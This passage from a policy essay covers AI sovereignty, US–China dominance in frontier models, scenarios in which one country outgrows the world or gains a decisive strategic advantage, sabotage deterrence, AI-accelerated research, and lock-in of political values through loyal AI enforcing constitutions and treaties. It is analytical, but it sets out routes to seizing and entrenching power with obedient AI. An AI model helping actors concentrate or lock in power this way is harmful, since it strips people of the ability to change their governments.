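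British advisers and executives think the country is doing too little to develop sovereign AI. The government's Council for Science and Technology warned in October 2026 that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" (Daws, 2026, *Council for Science and Technology urges UK AI sovereignty plan*). A few weeks earlier, technology executives had asked for £20 billion of investment (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*), compared with the £500 million that the government's Sovereign AI programme has.

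The narrow focus of the two newest projects in the table matters more here than their size. Cosine is building Lumen to write software, and Noetra's models are for machines in factories, hospitals and transport. Both may be sensible businesses, because the American chatbots are weaker competitors there or because customers will pay extra for security. But if national projects survive by leaving the general-purpose market to foreign companies, they give up the market where people ask political questions, such as whether their government is legitimate, and where a model's political values reach the public.

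### Whose models do people use?

American companies dominate the chatbot market outside China. OpenAI said in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* that it had 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026, most of them presumably on ChatGPT. Alphabet, Google's parent company, announced in October that the Gemini app had passed a billion monthly users, according to PPC Land. Everlyn and colleagues put Doubao, ByteDance's chatbot and China's nearest equivalent to ChatGPT, at 345 million monthly users. OpenAI's lead over both is larger than these figures suggest, because monthly counts include people who don't use a chatbot every week.

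DeepSeek's own chatbot does best where American ones are unavailable or expensive. Microsoft estimated in January 2026 that the chatbot had more than 40 percent of the market in Russia and around half in Belarus and Cuba, and that its use in Africa was two to four times as high as in other regions. These estimates come from a competitor and describe 2025, but the pattern is plausible because American companies restrict their services in Russia, Belarus and Cuba, and a free chatbot appeals to people with little money.

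Chinese developers have done even better with open-weight models. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, examines downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In the year to August 2025, Chinese models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads and models from American companies about 16 percent. Downloads are a poor measure of use, since a company may download a model once and serve it to millions of people, while an automated test may download the same files every day. CSET says Chinese developers now hold nine of the top ten places for quality among open models.

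They also miss the Chinese models inside other companies' products. In March 2026 the American company Cursor released a coding model called Composer 2 without naming the model it was built on. Within a day, a developer found an identifier in the software showing that the base was Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Wang reports that Thomson Reuters and Harvey, a legal software company that OpenAI has invested in, have also moved from closed American models to open Chinese ones. They wanted models that no supplier could withdraw, reprice or use to compete with them. A lawyer using Harvey may not know that the underlying model is Chinese. Chinese base models have therefore spread much more widely than Chinese political views, especially as companies that adapt a model can remove many of its restrictions.

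### Why users gather around a few suppliers

Training is a fixed cost, so the cost per user falls as a developer gains users. If a model costs $1 billion to train, that is $1 each for a billion users, about $3 each for Doubao's users, and more than $110 each for the nine million people of Switzerland. The larger company can charge less or spend more on the next model. Leicht adds that revenue pays for more computing power, users' conversations provide data for improving the product, and good models help engineers build better ones.

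Many people use whichever model comes with their phone, search engine or office software, which gives Google and Microsoft an advantage that no national start-up has. The best evidence on defaults comes from web search. In 2024 an American court that found Google had illegally maintained a monopoly noted that Microsoft's Bing handled about 80 percent of searches on Microsoft's Edge browser, where it was the default. Its share was small almost everywhere else. Some people may use Edge because they like Bing, but that could hardly explain such a large difference. Defaults may matter less for chatbots, which might be easier to compare than search engines. ChatGPT attracted its first hundred million users without being a default. Defaults probably matter most to people who don't much care which model they use.

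Organisations find it harder to switch AI systems than individuals do. Brookings describes how an organisation's data builds up in a supplier's system while its staff learn that supplier's tools, until a government hesitates to switch suppliers because public services would suffer. A ministry might keep a model it dislikes for the same reason it keeps old accounting software.

Governments are now selling AI in bundles too. In April 2026 the US Commerce Department invited American companies to form groups that could offer foreign buyers a complete package, from chips and data storage to models, security and applications. Chosen groups get benefits such as faster export licence reviews, and the programme excludes Chinese companies and technology (Simpson Thacher, *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals for American AI Exports Program*, 2026). Companies submitted 78 applications (US Department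 of Commerce, *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps*, 2026). In November the department selected 33 groups led by 19 companies, including Microsoft, IBM and Salesforce (Stan, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*, 2026).

The packages form what the US Department of Commerce calls the "menu" that American officials will offer abroad. In a department statement, one of its under secretaries said the programme would help ensure that the world's AI infrastructure rests on "American technology, standards, and values". He did not explain which values he meant, and the programme's published terms do not specify how models should answer political questions. But a country that buys chips, storage and software together will find it harder to replace only the model.

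It is too early to know how much difference the programme will make. IANS's *Indian American-led firms in US AI export push* (2026) notes that the chosen groups have won government support but not contracts. Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, worry that the programme will approve deals that companies would have made anyway. If they are right, American models will spread for commercial reasons, but the programme will get the credit.

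Diplomatic pressure may limit a country's choices more than export promotion does. The United Arab Emirates gained access to advanced American computing by accepting export controls and limits on its work with China, according to Song and colleagues. Brookings describes a draft State Department letter that Reuters reported in August 2026. Under the draft, members of Pax Silica, an American-led group that coordinates supplies of minerals, chips and AI, could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives" with conflicting expectations. The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organisation with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a joint project between Europe and Japan. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send the letter.

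### What keeps other systems alive?

A closed home market is the strongest protection against foreign competition, and China has the only one large enough to support frontier developers. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China, so Chinese developers can count on hundreds of millions of users even if foreign products are better. This protects a system whose answers on Chinese politics do differ. The closed market therefore preserves pluralism between states, but it reduces pluralism within China by denying people there a choice.

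Smaller countries cannot easily copy this, because shutting out one great power's models can leave them with the other's. Russia also restricts foreign technology, but if Microsoft's estimate is right, much of the resulting demand has gone to China's DeepSeek.

Public purchasing is a gentler form of protection. Public authorities in the EU buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and building work a year, and 1 percent of that would be twice the public money on offer for the gigafactories. Brookings wants governments to promise part of their spending in advance, as airlines did with their first orders for Airbus. Companies can borrow against guaranteed orders. Brookings also wants governments to let European, Japanese and Korean suppliers compete in one another's markets. The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act would let authorities consider more than price when they buy, but Brookings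 thinks the draft may not change many decisions. International trade rules limit how far governments can favour particular countries' suppliers, with exceptions for security.

European cooperation has sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed badly. Airbus had customers who had ordered aircraft and a company responsible for building them. Gaia-X, an attempt to create a European cloud computing network, had an association that wrote standards, but it had little money and nobody in charge of a product. After years of work it had not produced a rival to the American cloud companies. Europe's current AI programmes look more like Gaia-X than Airbus, with member states still competing over where the computing centres will go.

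Open weights do more to protect users than to preserve a variety of systems. They let a small country run a capable model and change its politics without paying to build one. But most of the best open models come from China, and a free model that performs almost as well as the leaders weakens the business case for building another. Some also come with conditions, such as Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5, which requires any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the model's name. Access to future versions is not guaranteed either. Leicht thinks Chinese companies are starting to abandon open releases altogether, though that change is far from complete. Kimi K3 and GLM 5.3 both came out with open weights in 2026. If open releases did end, users could keep the models they had, but these would fall further behind the closed ones each year.

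Local languages offer the least protection. India supports models for its own languages through the government-backed BharatGen and companies such as Sarvam AI, but it relies on American cloud services and chips. Large foreign models already work in many of these languages, and domestic models are not reliably better on questions about their own countries. A model for a language with a few million speakers may survive as a public service, like a national broadcaster, but it would need a permanent subsidy and users who preferred it to more capable models.

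Together these protections support two independent sources of frontier models, one American and one Chinese. Both rely on scale, and the Chinese one also relies on a closed market. Everyone else can adapt a model from one of the two or build a weaker one. More than two sets of political values could still survive. American companies already differ, as Gemini and Grok show, and an Indonesian ministry could retrain a Chinese model to reflect Indonesian views. But a third set of values would last only while its supporters could get new chips and either new base models or a large subsidy, and people in Washington or Beijing would control much of that supply.

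### What would dependence cost?

Almost nobody who writes about middle powers thinks they should try to make everything themselves. CSET argues that partial sovereignty is the normal condition, so policymakers should decide which parts to control rather than choose between full sovereignty and full openness. Singapore, for instance, tries to keep control of its data, rules and applications. A partner's partial sovereignty can also suit the United States very well. CSET, writing with American policymakers in mind, recommends keeping systems linked to the United States "attractive, scalable, and hard to replace".

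The disagreement is about whether being cut off or falling behind is the greater danger. Song and colleagues think most governments should worry more about falling behind. They argue that no state can have as much as it wants of control over AI, access to the best systems and a consistent national policy all at once. Only 32 countries have data centres built for AI, so most of the others cannot train frontier models. They recommend keeping enough domestic computing for essential services such as health care and defence, negotiating reliable access to foreign models, and using those models widely. In the paper's foreword, Tony Blair calls failure to use the best systems one of the greatest threats to sovereignty.

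Leicht takes this further, assuming that AI progress will continue or accelerate and that most of the gains will go to American developers, and asks what would happen to other countries. A country that protected a weaker national model would make its own companies less productive. It would then have to protect them too, and reopening would become more painful the longer this went on. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries successfully, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world at the time, unlike today's ageing middle powers. Such a country might remain comfortable by today's standards but lose any say in what the leaders in AI did. Leicht acknowledges that his conclusion depends on his assumptions. It depends most on whether being a few months behind continues to matter. It may well matter in computer security or financial trading, where one side's AI competes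 directly against another's, but probably not in most schools and tax offices.

Brookings gives more weight to the risk of losing access. The Fable 5 order came from an ally, and no contract with Anthropic could have prevented it. Brookings proposes "modular sovereignty", in which middle powers would share what needs scale, such as large training runs and computing centres, while each controlled its own applications. They would keep buying American technology and use Chinese open-weight models where these were cheap and safe. The aim is to have enough alternatives that no single supplier could force a political concession. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, likewise prefers small groups of countries with complementary strengths to seeking independence.

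Brookings estimates that a serious effort would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, while existing European and national schemes could plausibly raise only tens of billions. The effort would focus on robots and industrial systems, where the United States is less dominant, though China already accounts for more than half of the world's new industrial robots. Success there would give middle powers leverage to demand changes to foreign chatbots, but the underlying models would still belong to someone else.

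Each strategy threatens political variety in a different way. Countries that follow Blair's advice may stay rich and influential while their citizens and officials get more and more of their answers from American or Chinese systems. Countries that insist on their own models may keep their distinctive values but lose international influence. That loss matters a great deal because lock-in depends only on the values of powerful actors. A Swiss model with Swiss values would do little to prevent lock-in if Switzerland, and every country like it, no longer had any influence over what the United States and China decided.

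## Could the leading country end the rivalry?

If the United States and China remain the only builders of frontier models, different political values will survive only if neither country can dictate to the other. To dictate, a country would need what Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage in *Superintelligence* (2014), a lead large enough to dominate the world. The holder might never use it, but every other power would keep its values only with the holder's permission. A country could gain such a lead by developing the ability to disarm its rivals, or by growing so much faster than them that their power became negligible.

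The military route depends on how quickly AI could develop weapons. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who wants the United States and its allies to win the race, compares the possible military advantage to the one the American-led coalition had in the 1991 Gulf War. The coalition's equipment was perhaps 20 or 30 years more advanced than Iraq's. It defeated one of the world's largest armies in a ground war of about 100 hours and lost fewer than 300 soldiers. If AI systems could do ten years of weapons research in one, a country that got them two or three years before its rival could open a gap of the same size.

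Iraq had no nuclear weapons, though. To dominate China or Russia, a country would have to stop almost every nuclear missile its rival could launch, including those on submarines, because even one could destroy a city. Aschenbrenner thinks that better sensors, swarms of tiny drones and huge numbers of interceptors would make this possible. But the leading country could not rehearse the attack on the real targets, and a worried rival could build more missiles or hide them better. Even a government 95 percent sure of success would be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of losing cities. A country might therefore be far ahead in AI and still lack a decisive military advantage.

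### Outgrowing everyone else

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, explores how the leading country could end the rivalry through economic growth, without attacking anyone or breaking international rules. Davidson first observes that countries growing at the same steady rate keep their relative sizes. If the American economy is eight times the size of Britain's and both grow by the same percentage each year, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

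AGI could change this. Today a country cannot quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do all mental and physical work, a country could spend its output on more of them, which would produce more output to spend. The growth rate would then rise as the economy grew. Davidson represents this with the formula Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is the number of years and k is the strength of the feedback. Under this formula, an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so a bigger economy always grows faster.

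If two countries start with outputs of 30 and 20, and k is 0.001 per year, the larger initially grows at 3 percent a year and the smaller at 2 percent.

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Leader's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 20 | 60% |
| 20 | 75 | 33 | 69% |
| 30 | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| 33 | 3,000 | 59 | 98% |

The follower nearly triples its output, which is good growth by ordinary standards, but it ends with 2 percent of the total. Most of the change comes in the last few years. Four months after year 33, the formula gives the leader infinite output, which is impossible, so the formula can describe growth only until a country reaches physical limits.

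This result holds only if those limits are far away. Davidson calculates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of it. He thinks the best possible technology would let output double within weeks, but he acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the leader would keep roughly the same lead it started with.

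### Trade, copying and the other obstacles

The formula treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade benefit from one another's growth, so a trading bloc behaves more like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If it cut itself off, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country therefore must produce more than half of the world's output before it can outgrow everyone else.

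Davidson thinks the leader in AI could plausibly reach that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The American share is a quarter, so it cannot itself rise eightfold, but it would reach 73 percent if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's. Allies could also combine, and the United States and its allies already produce more than half of the world's output.

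A country with more than half of world output would still depend on others for essential goods. No country can make advanced chips alone, for example. To do so, the United States would have to rediscover what the Dutch company ASML knows about building the machines that print them. Davidson imagines that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third of its previous level. The leader would still have more than half of world output, and it would soon recover if its economy could double in a year or less. It could also withdraw from trade gradually, or threaten to withdraw in order to negotiate terms that let it keep pulling ahead.

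He is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of the leader's inventions to others. Copying is easier than inventing, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. In AI, OpenAI made similar systems much easier to build just by announcing its o1 model with a graph showing that it did better when it used more computing power on each answer. Once a developer sells access to a model, rivals can distil it by training their own models on its outputs, and buyers can take robots and chips apart to learn how they work.

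The leader's own companies would spread its technology too. Suppose American AI could design excellent robots. The factories, machines and workers needed to build them are mostly outside the United States, so American companies would compete to sell their AI's services to, say, German manufacturers. Workers in Germany would then build the robots, which would build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to forbid some of its companies' most profitable sales and accept that the country would be poorer in return for a larger share of the world economy.

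A government might also hesitate because of the precedent it would set. Among 100 people with equal wealth, 51 could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25. Anyone who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson thinks a shared ideology could hold a group of allies together, and that a single country would not face the problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

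He concludes that a country or bloc could outgrow the rest of the world if it had more than half of world output, accepted a temporary loss and made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He doubts that the United States is currently coordinated enough and thinks many Americans would object to impoverishing friendly democracies. He thinks the effort is most likely if the United States and its allies extended their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries, or if a small group seized power and used obedient AI to run the government and economy.

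A company might also outgrow the world, though Davidson thinks this less likely. If a company had a monopoly on frontier AI and $1 trillion worth of machines that could copy themselves every month, it would have $512 trillion worth after nine months. He estimates that the rest of the world's productive capital is worth about $400 trillion. He originally expected that, soon after AGI, such machines would take about a year to double, but he later thought the scenario more plausible. A government would have strong reasons to stop the company before that happened.

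### Resources beyond Earth

Davidson argues that the leading country might take nearly all of the sun's energy if the first country to reach it could exclude the others. Less than a billionth of that energy reaches Earth, and nobody yet owns the rest. A country that could collect it would have far more energy than all of today's economies use. But other countries would see the danger and might insist on shares in proportion to their economies. Davidson doesn't say which outcome is more likely.

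Even if countries claimed space resources only in proportion to their economic output, a temporary lead could become permanent. Suppose the United States reached 90 percent of world output because its technology was better. Once it had invented everything useful, other countries would eventually learn its technology and catch up. But if it claimed 90 percent of the solar system's resources while it was ahead, its rivals could match its technology and still have only a tenth of the resources. To restore the balance, technology therefore has to spread before the leader expands into space.

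### When does a lead feed on itself?

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Sytsma (2026) modelled the contest between a leader's growth and the spread of its technology. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a lead that reinforces itself until no policy by the follower could restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage gives the leader the capacity to dominate, but Sytsma does not claim that the leader would use it.

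His model tracks three gaps between a leading bloc and a following one. They concern the quality of AI, how widely each bloc uses it and how much computing hardware each has. Copying and investment by the follower usually shrink the gaps, but three mechanisms can widen them:

- In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research, so the gap in quality widens by itself.
- In a "development flywheel", wider use gives the leader's developers more experience and data. They build better AI, which people then use more widely.
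- In a hardware loop, the leader spends its extra income on computing power. This allows wider use, better AI and still more income.

The flywheel overcomes diffusion when the product of its two feedback strengths exceeds the product of the rates at which the two gaps fade. If each gap would fade by 20 percent a year on its own, the product of the fade rates is 0.04. Feedbacks of 0.1 and 0.3 multiply to 0.03, so the lead disappears, while two feedbacks of 0.3 multiply to 0.09, so the lead grows.

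Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every kind of work and that its owners can control it and rely on it. He leaves out alliances and other countries. He gives the leader a head start of between three months and two years, then runs 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values for the many unknown quantities.

In about a fifth of the simulations, the follower was on course to catch up. In 39 to 62 percent, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. To do that, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower's every year. In the rest, the gap was widening more slowly. A longer head start made hundredfold gaps more common but hardly changed how often the follower caught up.

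Of the 2,024 simulations that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent involved an intelligence explosion. Of the rest, the hardware loop accounted for 80 simulations and the flywheel alone for two. In a post about the report, Sytsma puts the median time to a hundredfold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 without one.

These percentages depend on Sytsma's assumptions, so they are not real-world odds. One number in his model determines whether the technology gap widens by itself. He drew it evenly from between −0.3 and 0.5, so it was positive in about five of every eight simulations before anything else happened. He based the lower end on research into how quickly knowledge becomes obsolete. For the upper end, he took the recent pace of progress in AI software, assumed that automated research would quadruple it, and guessed that half of this progress would matter to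 the wider economy and that a quarter of the leader's advantage would never spread. Someone who expected more copying would choose a lower range and find less dominance.

The model is more useful for showing when a follower could still act. Sytsma tested responses that began once the leader's income was five times the follower's. A strong effort to slow the leader's research and restrict its hardware prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of cases without an intelligence explosion, but in only 12 percent of cases with one. Limiting where the leader could sell its AI prevented that gap in only 19 percent and less than 1 percent of cases, respectively. Acting earlier usually helped more than acting forcefully later.

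The United States already restricts China's access to advanced chips, so it has the tools for the stronger policy if China ever takes the lead. China is the more likely follower and has fewer peaceful ways to slow the United States, although it can withhold the rare earth metals that American industry needs. If peaceful measures were not enough, China might consider sabotage.

### Would rivals act first?

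*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that a state that saw a rival approaching dominance through AI would sabotage the project rather than wait for defeat. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In their account, the state might begin by spying and secretly corrupting the work, then launch cyberattacks on the data centres' power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centres. If every power knew this, none would try to win outright. The paper calls the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction" and argues that it already describes the position of the great powers. It recommends that governments make the standoff safer by explaining in advance how they would respond and by keeping large data centres away from cities.

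This would help preserve political variety. The weaker power would only need to be able to damage the stronger one's AI, not match it, and damaging a data centre is much easier than building one. China's shortage of computing power would then matter less.

In a commentary for RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr (2025) questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power deters an attack by promising to retaliate afterward. Under the AI proposal, a state would have to strike a nuclear power's territory first, to stop research that had not yet harmed anyone. That looks more like Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981, except that Iraq could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

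The United States has faced a similar choice before. It did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme in the 1940s, and in 1964 President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked strike on China's. Both countries went on to build nuclear weapons. This is evidence, though not conclusive, that governments would rather live with a dangerous rival than start a war. American leaders expected to survive a nuclear-armed China, whereas the argument about AI concerns a rival that might be able to disarm or outgrow everyone else.

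Secret sabotage would be less dangerous, but it might not achieve much. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. AI developers can also keep copies of a model in several places. Destroying a data centre would deprive a rival of hardware and delay its work, but the rival would keep what it had learned.

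A rival state would also have difficulty knowing when to act. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that a state waiting for clear signs of an intelligence explosion could wait too long. Sytsma's simulations support this concern, because a follower's best chance comes early, when it has the least evidence that it needs to take the risk. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied to critics that a threat can deter without a precise trigger, since a leading country that does not know how far it can go has a reason to hold back. But the same uncertainty could lead a frightened government to attack a project that posed no threat.

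The threat of sabotage probably makes an open bid for world domination riskier. It would do less to deter the gradual economic growth that Davidson describes, because no single year's growth would seem to justify a war.

### Is the lead getting bigger?

Both the military and the economic routes become easier if AI speeds up AI research. The best direct evidence comes from one company, Anthropic. The independent evaluator METR studied it for 11 weeks from August to October 2026, with access to internal data and interviews with about 15 employees. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

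According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of it to help from AI. METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Its estimate of the current pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models. Most of the benchmark tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may be slower.

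Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at twice the best sustained pace of progress before AI contributed much to research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR thought it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration, because of what it expected from future models. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) noted that if each acceleration produced another, extending the trend would imply AI far beyond human ability within a year, though she called this extrapolation naive.

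Public models are also improving quickly. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) measured how many hours a skilled person would need for the tasks, mostly in software, that models complete in half of their attempts. The length of these tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months and has reached up to 27 hours.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), by contrast, found no significant acceleration of AI research as a whole, although AI had automated some parts of it. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), about 88 percent of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and Google credited its new model's unusually good score to more computing power and investment. Yet on 29 November Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building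 its successors was a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Both of Google's statements could be true. AI may have kept progress on its usual course when it would otherwise have slowed, or the effect may have grown since the October report. The companies also measured progress differently. But if two leading American laboratories differ this much, acceleration is not yet a steady advantage for the whole country.

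Faster progress does not necessarily mean a bigger lead. Suppose a Chinese developer is six months behind an American one. If both double their pace, the Chinese developer can close that gap in three months instead of six, so the lead shrinks in calendar time. If only the American developer doubles its pace, its lead after a year will equal 18 months of progress at the old pace. If the Chinese developer keeps up by copying each American model six months after its release, it will stay six months behind, but that gap will equal a year of progress at the old pace.

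The last two cases would worry anyone who hopes for a lasting rivalry. China's shortage of chips makes them more likely, because automated researchers need computing power to think and to run experiments. Companies are also becoming more secretive. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, to avoid helping other developers. Davidson thinks a leader would need this kind of barrier to diffusion. But Chinese developers have repeatedly stayed within months of the frontier, and they also use AI in their own research.

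METR's estimate gives a rough idea of the effect's size. If research runs at twice the old pace, instead of the four times that Sytsma supposed, and his other guesses are right, the technology gap would widen by about 17 percent a year on his logarithmic scale. A leader whose technology was 1.5 times as good as its rival's would be about 2.25 times as good after four years. This calculation assumes that only the leader's research speeds up and that a quarter of its advantage never spreads. That lead would be serious but far short of the sudden leap that would let a country disarm a nuclear power. The danger would be much greater if the pace kept doubling.

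### What would the winner do?

Aschenbrenner wants the democracies to win partly to protect pluralism. He says he does not know which values are right, so he prefers a society that experiments, competes and corrects its errors. A dictator with vastly superhuman AI could end such a society by using loyal machines to find every dissenter. Aschenbrenner hopes the United States and its allies will gain a comfortable lead, perhaps two years, and then offer China and others a bargain. The winners would share AI's benefits and leave other governments alone. In return, those governments would accept safety rules and give up building dangerous AI.

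MacAskill is much less confident that a winner would leave the future open. He expects a dominant country or alliance to emerge after AGI, and he thinks it would probably take steps to make its position permanent. His argument doesn't assume that its leaders would be wicked, because staying in power helps people protect whatever they value. A democratic government might even think it reckless to allow a future in which fascists could take over.

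Such a government could also make its rule permanent without planning to from the start. In a process MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a government secures itself for ten years, uses that time to secure the next 20, and then uses those to secure another 40. Each step could look like a reasonable precaution, especially if new weapons and ideologies were appearing every few months. By the time anyone proposed permanent rule, the government might already have the surveillance to impose it and machines that follow its orders.

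MacAskill also suggests that some of the American founders' values might last for an extremely long time if the United States wins and builds liberal principles into institutions that AI enforces. Aschenbrenner would presumably welcome this outcome, since those principles protect disagreement. But a constitution can guarantee free speech while making itself impossible to amend. People would then have pluralism within their state but could never replace it with something different.

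America's conduct after 1945 supports both men to some extent. It alone had nuclear weapons for four years and did not use them to force the Soviet Union to submit. But it had few bombs at first and a war would have been terrible, so its restraint does not show how it would have behaved with a decisive advantage. It did reshape politics in the countries it had defeated. American officials drafted most of Japan's constitution and, with Britain and France, oversaw the founding of a democratic West Germany. Both countries became much freer and more like the victors. The United States also tolerated allies such as France that defied it, but helped overthrow elected governments in Iran in 1953 and Guatemala in 1954.

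The way a country won would affect what it did next. If Davidson is right that outgrowing the world takes a concerted effort to stop technology from spreading, a government that tightly controls its companies would have a better chance of doing so than one that has to bargain with them. A small group that had seized power might have the best chance, and it would be the least likely to protect dissent. An alliance of democracies would be a more hopeful winner, because its members would have different laws and interests and could object to one another's plans. Those objections would matter only if the members kept enough power of their own.

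China would also have to believe the promise to leave it alone. Once the United States had a decisive advantage, nobody could enforce that promise, and a new president might want to break it. If the Chinese government doubted the promise, it would have more reason to sabotage American AI while it still could.

Even if the United States kept its word, China's rulers would govern by American permission and without the most advanced AI. They might keep their own political values, and their people might be no freer than before. But any remaining diversity of political values would depend on American restraint instead of competition between national AI systems.

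## Could several powers freeze their values side by side?

Political values could become permanent even if no country ever gains a decisive advantage. Suppose twenty political orders have a real chance of governing some powerful state over the next few centuries. They include today's democracies and one-party states, monarchies, religious republics, and kinds of government that nobody has designed yet. Then AGI arrives, and the world settles into three blocs. One has a liberal constitution that nobody can amend, one has permanent party rule, and one has a state religion. None of them can defeat another, and no group can leave to found a fourth.

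This would be global value lock-in as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define it. Before the settlement, powerful actors might have adopted any of twenty sets of values. Afterwards they hold three and are very unlikely ever to adopt any of the other seventeen. Even a revolution that turned the party state into a second religious state would not widen the range. Each bloc still runs on its own AI, so the rivalry continues but has not prevented lock-in. MacAskill notes in his essay for Forethought that there is no sharp line between lock-in and weaker ways that early events constrain later ones. Three surviving orders are therefore a milder case than one, but they still exclude most of the values that were once possible.

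A multilateral lock-in requires preventing change from inside each bloc and change caused by other blocs. Loyal AI could prevent internal change, and treaties or very strong defences might stop the blocs from changing one another.

### Fixing values at home

A bloc could fix its values at home much as a world government could, by having loyal AI enforce its constitution. In MacAskill's version, the AI systems in the army and police would also watch for anyone building AI with other loyalties. A later leader who wanted to change the constitution would need the help of AI systems designed to prevent such changes.

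The population might also lose the wish to change the regime. MacAskill expects most future minds to be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and thinks parents may eventually be able to choose their children's. He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate his personality and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. If people could edit their own convictions, a party member might prove his loyalty by making it irreversible. Such citizens would sincerely approve of the regime, so it would need no secret police. These possibilities are much more speculative than loyal AI officials, and a state could fix its values without them.

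Rivals make it harder for a power to freeze its values. *AGI and Lock-in* points out that a single dominant institution could halt technological progress if new situations threatened to destabilise its AI. If a bloc did this while a neighbour kept advancing, it would eventually be unable to defend itself against that neighbour, so a bloc that wants permanent values has to secure its borders first.

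### Treaties that neither side could break

Governments can promise to leave one another alone, but they cannot bind their successors. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, thirty years after signing it. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon showed how this inability to make binding promises can cause wars that both sides would rather avoid.

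Suppose two equally strong powers, A and B, share resources worth 100. If they fight, the winner takes everything, but each side suffers losses worth 10. Fighting now is worth 40 to each side (an even chance of 100, minus 10), so both prefer an equal split, which is worth 50. But both expect A to grow stronger, and in ten years A will have an 80 percent chance of winning, which will make fighting worth 70 to A and only 10 to B. A will then be able to demand at least 70, leaving B with 30 or less. If we ignore what the two earn in the meantime, B does better by attacking now, which is worth 40. If A could bind itself to an equal split permanently, both would get 50 and neither would want a war.

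AGI might let rival powers make binding agreements. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that powers with different values could jointly design AI systems to represent a compromise between them, then give those systems the military means to enforce it. In MacAskill's version, two governments would agree on a treaty and verify that every military and law-enforcement AI in both countries was built to respect it. They would need to examine how the systems work inside, which would require much better methods than exist now. If a later president ordered an attack that broke the treaty, no army would carry it out. MacAskill thinks both sides would probably want some such treaties, because wars and economic conflicts waste resources, though not all of the treaties would have to be permanent.

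In the example, A becomes much stronger, which would have changed the split without the treaty. The treaty keeps the peace by keeping the split equal. If A and B stand for different political values, each set of values keeps its share of the world's resources however much its strength or popularity changes.

A treaty could also protect official values directly. In the Peace of Augsburg of 1555, the Catholic and Lutheran rulers of the Holy Roman Empire agreed that princes could choose either faith for their territories. Subjects who objected could emigrate. The treaty did not protect Calvinists, but several princes adopted Calvinism anyway, and the disputes that followed helped cause the Thirty Years' War in 1618. AI enforcement might have stopped those princes from converting. That could have prevented the war, and it would have limited the empire to two official faiths.

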